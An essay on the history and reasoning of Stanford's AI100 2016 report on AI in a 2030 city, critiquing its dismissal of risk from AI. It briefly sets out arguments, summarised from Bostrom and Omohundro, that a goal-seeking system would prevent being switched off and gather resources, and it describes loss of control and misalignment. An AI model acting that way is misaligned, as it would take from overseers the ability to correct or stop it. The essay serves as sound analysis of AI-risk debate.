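# The Stanford One Hundred Year Study's 2016 Report on AI and Life in 2030

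## Where the study came from and what people feared in 2014 and 2015

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project that brings experts together about every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on people and society. It began in December 2014. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016, and its later reports are from 2021 and 2026. The first report looked fifteen years ahead at life in a typical North American city and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". This finding was part of an argument that AI researchers had been having since at least 2009, partly in the newspapers. The argument drew far more public attention in 2014 and 2015.

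A specialised AI system does one kind of task, such as driving a car or reading medical scans. Skill at one task is little evidence of skill at another. Grosz and Stone (2018) pointed out in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that being able to help drive a car does not enable a system to fold laundry, because the two tasks need very different algorithms. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would match skilled people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed people in nearly all of them. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

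In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines above some level of ability would be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements to make, and would eventually leave human abilities far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers called it the Singularity, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recounts. If Good was right, the step from general AI to superintelligence could be short, and people might have little time to correct a system whose aims differed from theirs. Even without an intelligence explosion, people could lose control slowly.

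### The 2008–09 panel

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2007 to 2009. In 2008 he commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's page about the panel lists 25 members and includes their written instructions, which mention I. J. Good by name and ask the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

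Horvitz was at first unsympathetic to the people raising these concerns. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he complained that technologists were "replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of days. But he thought computer scientists would eventually have to make a statement of their own.

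The panel divided into three groups. The near-term group discussed privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that learns about its victims. The legal and ethical group asked who is liable when an autonomous system does costly, unforeseen harm, and how people are affected by dealing with machines that show feelings they do not have. The third group, chaired by David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, considered speculative long-term outcomes.

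After some months of email and telephone calls, the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which involves moving genetic material between organisms. The AAAI chairs wanted to recall that meeting, but they also stressed that the biologists had recently halted some of their experiments and needed answers urgently, whereas AI was a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" whose scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing.

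That description comes from the interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in which Horvitz and Selman (2009) recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The panel's members still saw value in research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to reduce surprises. Some wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and classify the forms it could take, because this technical work would help show how likely each form was and what would follow from it. The long-term group also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

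Horvitz and Selman gave no probability for any of this. They wrote of sharing with outsiders the rationale for the "overall comfort of scientists", but did not give it. The closest thing to it is the remark about the field's disappointing pace, which bears on when very capable machines might arrive but hardly at all on whether people could control them.

The members were also less united than "overall skepticism" suggests. McAllester chaired the group that reported this skepticism, yet he told a fellow computer scientist that the Singularity could come in the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually, according to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Grosz's 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control among the panel's findings.

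Selman's own view changed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk looking back on the panel five years later, he recalled that the warnings of 2009 had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist". By then he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had long ago developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed the system would be given a picture of its surroundings, and machine perception could now provide one. The panel had been calm partly because progress was slow, but Selman said the field had not predicted the success of deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks), and many researchers had given up on neural networks before it came.

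### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz concluded from the panel that one meeting could not deal with so many questions. In *Reflections and Framing* (2014), the founding document of AI100, he proposed a programme that would run for a hundred years and keep an archive for later panels to build on. He wanted a university as host because he thought it the most stable kind of institution for the purpose. He approached Stanford early in 2014, and Stanford agreed that June. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor who helped to launch the study, made the same case in Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015), saying that nobody can be sure what AI will mean in 50 or 70 years, but it is "a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around". Horvitz and his wife paid for the study with an endowment meant to last as long as Stanford exists, according to Horvitz's *One Hundred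 Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees AI100. About every five years, as it did for the 2016 report, the committee chooses a topic, writes a charge, and recruits a Study Panel. The panel works for about a year and then publishes its assessment and recommendations. The committee then takes the findings to the people and organisations they concern.

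Both bodies drew heavily on the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Barbara Grosz of Harvard chaired the first Standing Committee, and four of its seven members (Grosz, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell) had sat on the AAAI panel. Five of the seventeen members of the first Study Panel had also sat on it, including the Study Panel's chair, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. AI100 lists Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another member of the AAAI panel, as the current chair of the Standing Committee.

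Horvitz's framing document lists 18 examples of topics the panels might study. Three are about progress and its uses: which technical advances and surprises to expect, where AI could do the most good, and why methods that already worked were so slow to reach hospitals and roads. On the last topic, Horvitz wrote that people were dying because of the delay, and that missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about AI.

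Seven more topics deal with society at large: privacy, democracy, law, ethics, economics, warfare and crime. Some of the questions Horvitz raised under them are still relevant. He asked what would happen to freedom of thought once people could train systems to covertly change how others vote, and whether a machine that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is a machine. Another three topics concern how people interact with machines: how pilots or surgeons should pass control back and forth with automated systems, how software might make up for known weaknesses in human thinking, and how people will feel about machines that resemble them. Neuroscience, the philosophy of mind (including the possibility of machine consciousness) and communication with the public each get a topic.

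The remaining two topics directly concern danger from AI itself. Under "Safety and autonomy", Horvitz asked how engineers could specify and verify safe behaviour, and whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act and turn to a person for help. Under "Loss of control of AI systems", he described the fear that superintelligences might arise that do not act in accordance with human wishes, and that "such powerful systems ...". He allowed that this could happen quickly or slowly and insidiously. He asked whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about, and what people could do in advance to make them less likely.

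Horvitz, the founder of AI100, was therefore thinking about superintelligence and loss of control from the start, and a later panel that passed over them could not claim that nobody had thought of them. He treated the subject as a research question in the passage just described, but a few lines later he treated it as a problem of public mood: "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." He expected studies to reduce anxiety either by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by guiding efforts to make them less likely. He did not discuss what should happen if a study found that the danger was real and had no remedy to offer. Under the topic of psychology, he also asked what the basis is for fears about superintelligence, and under communication he asked whether anxiety, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down valuable research.

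The memo's wording also seems to have shifted slightly in the same direction. In January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) quoted the memo's question about what research should address "the possibility of the rise of a dangerous superintelligence". The version on Stanford's website refers instead to "concerns about the rise" of one. The change is small and may be only an editor's tidying, but it moves the focus from the danger to people's worry about it.

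### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Horvitz took his proposal to Stanford before most of the famous warnings, so AI100 did not begin as a reply to them. On 1 May 2014, while Stanford was still considering it, the physicist Stephen Hawking published an opinion piece in The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had supposed. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Part of the case, which Russell and colleagues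 summarise from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, does not depend on the machine being malicious. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot complete the task while it is off. It also has a reason to gather information, resources and freedom of action, because these help with almost any task.

The most widely repeated remarks were much shorter. In August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, speculated on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reported. On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that, if he had to guess, AI was "probably" the greatest existential threat. The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), like many others, left out that he was guessing. On 2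 December, two weeks before AI100 opened, Hawking said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with a machine that redesigned itself. Soon afterwards Bill Gates wrote, "I don't understand why some people are not concerned", a remark that *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) grouped with those of Musk and Hawking. None of the three men gave a date or a probability in these remarks.

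The open letter of 11 January 2015 was more sober. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It calls for research to make AI robust and beneficial ("our AI systems must do what we want them to do") and cites the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a forerunner. The institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, had held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, and more than 70 researchers were on the first list of signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Over 8,000 people had signed by the time the research agenda appeared in a journal. Musk gave $10 million on 15 January for the kind of research the letter called for, as Stop Killer Robots noted.

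The attached agenda by Russell and colleagues went further, with a section on keeping control of very capable systems. They argued that the work was worth starting early even if general AI was unlikely, as long as the chance of achieving it was more than negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. People sceptical about superintelligence could accept this argument, and some signed the letter. The signatories include Bostrom and Musk, but also Horvitz and Selman, and at least four of the seventeen people who would write the 2016 report: Erik Brynjolfsson, Oren Etzioni, Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes.

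## Why the first panel looked only at a North American city in 2030

Horvitz's 18 topics were too many for one report, so the Standing Committee had to decide what the first panel should cover. It wrote its charge in August 2015, and all seven members signed it, including Horvitz. In *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*, Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015) wanted the panel to identify advances in AI that might come over the next 15 years, work out how these could affect daily life, and discuss how design and policy could improve the outcome. They named ten things that AI would probably affect by 2030: work, transportation, healthcare, the environment, urban planning, public safety, community engagement, governance, personal relationships and people's perception of themselves. They also thought surprises were likely, including "unanticipated new AI competencies",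 a phrase the panel could have cited if it wanted to discuss general AI.

Lack of time was one of the committee's main reasons for keeping the study narrow. Grosz and Stone recalled in 2018 that the committee had expected to have several years to shape the project, bring in people from the social sciences and humanities, and choose a topic. Within a few months, however, AI was entering daily life so fast, and attracting so much public interest and scrutiny, that the committee drew up a much shorter schedule. Grosz and Stone did not say whose scrutiny they meant, but these were the months just after Hawking's and Musk's remarks and the open letter, so those warnings may have helped to hurry the study.

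### The reasons for a city, a continent and a date

The committee considered three other designs, as it explained in the preface to AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The panel could have surveyed the subfields of AI and the state of each, or examined in depth a single technology, such as machine learning, or a single area of use, such as healthcare. The committee preferred a broader theme because AI's uses will affect one another and depend on other changes in society. In The Daily Texan's *UT professor leads first panel for 100 year artificial intelligence study* (2016), Grosz said the study's members had wanted to avoid "single-focus isolated topics" and to place the technology in the world, where its effects can be seen.

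None of the three rejected designs was a study of general AI or of loss of control, although Horvitz had put loss of control on his list a year earlier. A related question still came up at an AI conference in the summer of 2015, where Grosz set an exercise for six groups and asked one of them to think of a costly or catastrophic outcome of deployed AI systems and of ways the field could make it less likely.

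A city suited the broad theme. The committee wrote that most people live in large urban areas and that cities have been central to most of human experience. Grosz and Stone added that many AI technologies are likely to come together in the lives of city residents. A study of healthcare alone would include the software that reads someone's scan at a clinic, but not the self-driving car that took them there or the robot vacuum cleaner at home.

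The decision to cover only one region had more to do with time. According to Grosz and Stone, cities and cultures vary too much around the world for the panel to have dealt with them adequately on its short schedule. The committee probably chose the region its members knew. All seven worked in North America, as did 15 of the 17 people who joined the panel. The committee still expected the findings to have "broader global relevance", and it planned to make later studies more international.

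The committee gave no separate reason for choosing 2030. The year is 15 years after the panel's charge, and the panel also looked back 15 years. Fifteen years covers three rounds of a study that reports about every five years, so later panels could check the first panel's forecasts. In the preface, the committee hoped that its successors would find the report useful "for both its failures and successes". Nobody involved is on record as choosing 2030 with general AI in mind.

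### The seventeen members

Peter Stone, who works on robotics and machine learning, chaired the panel and assembled it with the committee. Thirteen of the 17 members worked at universities. Three worked for companies: Rodney Brooks at the robot maker Rethink Robotics, Ece Kamar at Microsoft Research, and Astro Teller at X, the Google offshoot that was then developing self-driving cars. The remaining member, Oren Etzioni, ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

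Most of the panelists were AI researchers. Like Brooks, Greg Hager of Johns Hopkins and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built robots. Julia Hirschberg of Columbia studied speech and language, Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay studied machines that learn by trial and error, and Kamar studied how people and computers can work together. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia, David Parkes of Harvard and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California worked on how agents, whether people or programs, compete and cooperate. William Press of the University of Texas at Austin was a computational scientist. The panelists from outside computing were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, the law professor Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, and AnnaLee Saxenian of the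 University of California, Berkeley, who studied regional economies.

These people were well equipped to discuss self-driving cars, robots and jobs, but the panel was weaker elsewhere. It had no physician, although healthcare was one of its subjects, and no philosopher. No member was known mainly for deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances, and none worked mainly on long-term safety. Etzioni had, however, co-written a paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, as *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, pointed out. The post was about an article in which he dismissed fears of extermination.

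The members knew of the debate, since some had sat on the AAAI panel and some had signed the open letter. But Tambe was the only member who had led a group on the AAAI panel, and that group covered short-term advances, according to slides Grosz showed in 2015. McAllester, who had led the long-term group, did not join the new panel.

In the preface the committee described the panel's members as diverse in specialty, region, gender and career stage. Two years later Grosz and Stone conceded that haste had left the panel "less geographically and field diverse than ideal". By then the committee itself had added members from the social sciences and humanities.

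The panel started work in the autumn of 2015 with no earlier report to follow. Its members held online meetings to work out where in city life AI would matter most over the next 15 years. In February 2016 they met at AAAI's annual conference and drafted sections of the report in a single day. After several rounds of revision, they met again in July at another AI conference to agree on the main messages, which they printed in the margins. The report came out on 1 September. The panel thanked Grosz in it for mediating "between two large, very passionate committees", so there were evidently disagreements, but the panel didn't say there what they were about, and neither did Grosz and Stone in their account.

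### The eight domains and the omissions

The panel chose the eight domains where it thought AI was already having, or would have, the greatest effect: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* (2016) classed five as areas of application and three, including employment, as kinds of impact.

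The panel named a main challenge for each domain. In transportation and robotics, it was making the hardware safe and reliable. In healthcare and education, it was making the software work smoothly with doctors and teachers. In low-resource communities and public safety, it was gaining public trust. The panel discussed models that predict which children are at risk of lead poisoning in low-resource communities, and surveillance drones and predictive policing (software that forecasts crime) for public safety. In employment, the challenge was people's fear that machines would push them aside. In entertainment, it was the risk that people would interact less with one another. The panel did not name controlling a system more capable than its users as the main challenge in any domain.

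Several subjects from the charge did not become domains, including the environment, governance, personal relationships and self-perception. The panel touched on some of them elsewhere, when it discussed how self-driving cars would change the layout of cities and in the report's closing part on public policy. Grosz's 2015 slides had listed "sustainability" and "governing, democracy and freedom" as possible domains, but the panel used neither. The slides also listed "public safety and defense", which became "public safety and security" in the report.

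The committee did at least explain why it left out defence. It wrote that military applications were outside the scope of a study about life in North American cities, and that it did not mean to minimise their importance. Stone told The Daily Texan that later studies might cover them. The argument about scope is rather weak, because the panel covered the use of AI at the border, which is no more a feature of city life than defence is.

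The preface has no similar notice about general AI. Grosz and Stone explained in 2018 that the panel concentrated on specialised AI because general AI was "much further from realization", and that it had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or pessimistic. Both choices rested on judgements about what was likely to happen, which the panel could not derive from an instruction to study a city. Software able to do most jobs would change life in Toronto or Houston as much as anywhere else. If the study's scope did exclude general AI, it must have done so through the 2030 date.

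### What forecasters expected by 2030

The best-known forecasts available in 2015 came from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They published a short version of the results in 2014 and the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". This is close to general AI, but the standard is a typical person rather than a skilled one. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

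Nobody in the survey gave a probability for 2030, but the medians allow a rough estimate. If the probability rises in a straight line from 10% in 2022 to 50% in 2040, it reaches about 28% in 2030 (10 + 40 × 8/18). The same calculation for each of the survey's four groups gives figures between 19% and 28%.

| Group | Answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Straight-line estimate for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
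| Attendees of conferences on general AI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 28% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 23% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 21% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 19% |
| All respondents | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 28% |

The last column is only an illustration. It combines the median answers to two questions, so it may not match what any single respondent believed, and it assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between them. If respondents thought most of the chance lay in the later 2030s, the figure for 2030 would be closer to 10%. It could not be lower than 10%, because the chance of general AI by 2030 includes the chance of it by 2022. Anyone who accepted the survey's medians therefore had to allow at least a one-in-ten chance that general AI would arrive within the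 panel's 15 years.

Readers had good reason to be wary of the medians. Only 31% of the people invited had answered, and response rates ranged from 65% among the general-AI conference-goers to 10% among the Greek researchers. About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Researchers who thought the idea confused may have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To test whether such sceptics were missing from the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers, far too few to tell. The averages also left out anyone who answered "never", as 4% did for the 50% question. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to produce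 well-founded predictions.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh suspected that Müller and Bostrom's sample leaned towards early dates, because its largest group consisted of people who were trying to build general AI. In early 2017 he put the same question to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, and reported the results in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). The AI researchers' median dates were 2035 for a 10% chance of general AI and 2061 for a 50% chance. The roboticists' were 2033 and 2065. Walsh also asked readers of the news website The Conversation, whose medians of 2026 and 2039 were much closer to those in Müller and Bostrom's survey. On Walsh's figures, the typical expert put the chance of general AI by 2030 below 10%.

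Walsh's results came out after the panel had reported, but a survey by Etzioni, one of the panel's members, was available in 2016. He asked AAAI's fellows when superintelligence would arrive. None of the 80 who replied said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, and the rest said later or never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. This is evidence that senior researchers thought superintelligence was far off. It is weaker evidence about general AI, which could come first. The answer options also broke at roughly 2026 and 2041, so the results give no figure for 2030.

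Opinion has since moved towards earlier dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a later survey with a harder test, in which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2027. The panel could not have known that, and the evidence of 2015 and 2016 gave it fair grounds for calling general AI by 2030 unlikely. But even with 2030 as its chosen year, the panel needed to argue for this claim, since experts disagreed about it and some of the most-cited people in the field put the chance well above zero.

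### Arguments for and against the narrow scope

The narrow scope made the study manageable. The panel's seventeen members had other jobs and about a year to finish, and they drafted much of their text in a day. They could not have covered the whole future of AI. Horvitz had learned from the AAAI panel that such a group could not cover so much.

A named place and date also make forecasts easier to check. The AAAI panel had attached no date or probability to its skepticism, so later events could not easily prove it wrong. The 2016 panel wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" and described how this would change a typical North American city by 2030, so later readers could compare its forecast with actual cities.

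A report organised this way could also help governments. AI100 wrote for local and national officials as well as for researchers, companies and the public. The panel counted at least sixteen federal agencies in the United States that oversaw parts of the economy related to AI, and city governments have their own departments for roads, schools and police. Advice about self-driving cars or predictive policing can go to an office with the power to act on it. In 2015 it was much less clear which office should receive advice about general AI, or what that office could have done.

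These are good reasons for a first study to leave general AI to a later one, but they don't support any conclusion about it. The committee chose everyday life in a city as the subject. The committee and Stone then recruited people whose expertise was mostly in applications, and the panel divided the subject into eight domains, none of which covered loss of control. Because of this narrow scope, a reader who learns that leading experts spent a year on the future of AI, and that loss of control isn't among their eight domains, may well wrongly suppose that they looked for the danger and didn't find it.

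Dividing the work by domain also made general AI harder to consider. The panel wrote that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". If so, it makes sense to study transportation and education separately, because progress in one is of little use for predicting the other. General AI would be an exception, since one system would improve in all eight domains at once. The committee had picked its theme to see how AI's uses interact, but eight separate forecasts are likely to miss one kind of interaction, a single system taking over many of those uses.

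People may also need to prepare for something well before it happens. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, ten years after the end of the period the panel studied. If making such a machine safe takes ten or twenty years of research, much of that work falls before 2030. The panel's charge included helping to shape future outcomes for the better, so even members who were sure that general AI was decades away could reasonably have discussed this research.

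A short notice in the preface could have prevented most of the confusion. On page 3, the committee told readers that the study did not cover military uses and that this omission did not mean the subject was unimportant. In its summary on page 4, the panel stated its "no cause for concern" finding without a similar notice.

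## What the 2016 report said about general AI and threats to humankind

The panel wrote about a dozen sentences on general AI and threats to humankind in a 52-page report. Most of them are in the summary and overview at the front, and many readers probably stopped there. The words "superintelligence", "singularity" and "existential" do not appear. The panel called general AI "general purpose" AI, in quotation marks. The table lists the main passages in page order, with the support the panel offered for each.

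| Page | The panel's claim | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | There is "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" | The next sentence, on goals and intent |
| 4 | No machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" exist or are likely in the near future | None |
| 5 | Fear and suspicion would slow AI or drive it underground, "impeding important work" on safety | None |
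| 6 | The "frightening, futurist portrayals" in films and novels are fictional | AI's actual uses, which are mostly beneficial |
| 6 | There is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible" | None |
| 7 | No "general purpose" AI currently exists | Each application takes years of specialised work |
| 10 | Near-term systems are unlikely to "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people" | None |
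| 12 | AI improves bit by bit and does not arrive as "a bolt from the blue" | The history of AI |
| 39 | AI is "highly unlikely" to replace all human jobs within a generation | Employment usually changes gradually |
| 42 | Advances will come without "sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves" | None |
| 48 | Misunderstanding and "scare-mongering" could turn people against useful technology | None |

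The panel gave no support for six of these eleven claims. The report has 161 footnotes, but none cites research on long-term risk.

The report could have cited plenty of earlier work on these threats. The reading list in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes I. J. Good's paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on AI and global risk, and Bostrom's "The superintelligent will", about the motives a very capable machine would have. Two panelists, Etzioni and Tambe, had worked on part of the problem. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to define harm precisely enough for a machine to avoid it, and what a machine should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goals. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) replied in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*.

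### What the panel meant by AI

The panel used the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of AI as the activity of making machines intelligent, where intelligence is the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment" (page 12).

By this definition, intelligence varies by degree along several dimensions. The panel put thermostats, pocket calculators, Go-playing programs and animal brains on a single spectrum. It held that a calculator differs from a human brain in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", not in kind, though it added that nothing else yet matches the human brain's versatility.

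Since generality is one of the dimensions, general AI should lie further along the spectrum. The panel's forecasts, however, covered only separate products, each built for its own job. It expected self-driving cars and delivery vehicles, robots that carry parcels and clean offices, software that takes a first look at medical scans before a radiologist checks them, and tutoring programs that help teachers without replacing them. It also expected some older AI methods to return once researchers ran into the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone (page 17). Grosz and Stone were more explicit in 2018, writing that a general-purpose capability that could be added to any device "remains science fiction".

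### Whether the threat was imminent

The finding on page 4 is about timing, so someone who expected AI to endanger humanity in 2045 could accept it. Stuart Russell, who criticised the report in other respects, did accept it, according to an article on the website gotcha!. The panel never said how soon "imminent" is, but the same paragraph discusses the years up to 2030, so the word most naturally refers to that period. The panel contrasted its finding with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press, without naming any prediction or anyone who had made one.

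The report's reason was that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intent of its own, and nobody was likely to do so soon. The claim about machines in 2016 is hard to dispute. The panelist Rodney Brooks had suggested in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that the robot with the most volition in the world was perhaps the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his former company, and the Roomba does not know that people exist. The panel gave no argument for its forecast that such a machine was unlikely to be built soon.

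Even a well-supported forecast that something is unlikely would not show that there is no cause for concern. "Unlikely" can mean one chance in five or one in a thousand, and the difference matters a great deal when the outcome is a threat to humankind. Russell and colleagues had made this point with their comparison to home insurance, in the agenda attached to the open letter that at least four panelists signed. The panel needed to give a rough probability, or at least a reason to think it was tiny.

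The same summary has a better argument. The AI systems of 2016 were "highly tailored to particular tasks", and each had taken years of specialised work. AlphaGo, which had just beaten a human champion at Go, could only play Go. A machine like that cannot take control of anything else, whatever its goals are. This supports the claim about timing quite well, provided that the systems of the next fifteen years would be just as narrow.

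For that, the panel relied on its expectation of gradual progress. Yet its account of self-driving cars shows how quickly abilities can change. In 2004, no team completed a desert challenge for self-driving vehicles held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Eight years of "speedy and surprising progress" followed, and by 2015 mainstream companies were developing and deploying autonomous cars, which few people had predicted in 2000 (page 20). The panel partly conceded the point on page 42, adding that small improvements "can occasionally lead to novel, game-changing applications". Techniques can therefore improve steadily while what people can do with them changes abruptly.

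### Whether superhuman machines are possible

The sentence about superhuman robots on page 6 goes much further than saying that a threat is not imminent. It says, with the phrase "or probably even possible", that such robots probably could never exist. Horvitz's founding memo had left open whether the feared outcomes were possible. The panel gave no argument or source for its answer.

The sentence could be read as a claim only about physical robots, since "race" and "robots" suggest the metal armies seen in films. Several panelists knew from experience how hard it is to build even one reliable robot, and they expected the cost of dependable hardware to restrict robots to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. But high costs do not make more capable robots impossible, and the warnings of 2014 were mainly about superintelligence, which would not need a robot body.

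On a broader reading, the claim fits badly with the panel's own definition of intelligence. If a calculator and a brain differ only in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, a superhuman machine would go further along the same dimensions, and the panel gave no reason why the human brain should be at the end of any of them. It gave examples of machines that had already overtaken people, such as systems that schedule thousands of flights a day and programs that do better at some narrowly defined visual tasks. It expected cars to have superhuman sensing before long. But machines lacked generality. In the appendix, the panel wrote that building intelligence on any reasonable scale "invariably requires many different ideas to be integrated" (page 52). This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it does not show that the task is impossible.

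Brooks had come closer to arguing for impossibility in 2014, when he questioned whether brains and computation are the same kind of thing. But he left that question open ("Maybe, but perhaps not") and estimated that a machine with a will of its own would take "most likely, centuries". The report's sentence therefore goes further than what Brooks, one of its more sceptical authors, had published under his own name.

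It also seems to have been a minority view among senior researchers. In Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows, 25% said that superintelligence would never arrive, according to AI Impacts. The other three-quarters expected it eventually, although some may have expected it only in the very distant future. Only 41% of the people Etzioni asked replied. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected high-level machine intelligence within the century, though that finding bears less directly on superhuman machines.

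### Whether danger requires intent

The panel's argument about the imminent threat works only with a premise that it never stated, the second of these three steps:

1. No machine with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent exists, and none is likely soon.
2. Only a machine of that kind could threaten humankind.
3. Therefore AI is not an imminent threat to humankind.

Two panelists had argued for something like the second step in late 2014. Brooks wrote that a malevolent AI would need an intent to act and an understanding of human motives, and that deep learning does not give a machine intent or goals. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a post from the University of Washington's computer science department, reported Etzioni's complaint that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared an AI that acts for its own purposes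 to a calculator that decides to make its own calculations. These are reasonable answers to the fear that machines will turn on their makers, as in the films Brooks listed, from *2001* to *I, Robot*. But AI can also do harm without being hostile.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of risk: misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI; misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent; and accidents, in which harm follows from decisions whose consequences nobody realised. Only misalignment involves anything like intent in the machine.

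The panel wrote on page 10 that near-term AI systems are unlikely to choose to hurt people, but that people will be able to use AI for harmful purposes. The gravest misuse might well come in war, which the study did not cover. The Standing Committee had warned on page 3 of "potentially destabilizing developments and deployments" in AI for defence. Because the panel had not studied weapons, its finding that AI posed no imminent threat to humankind covers, at most, the threats it did examine.

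Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents, in June 2016, a month before the panel's last meeting. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge, for example, when people specify the wrong objective for a machine-learning system. Such behaviour does not require the machine to want anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes a fuller definition from the 2016 paper, in which a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

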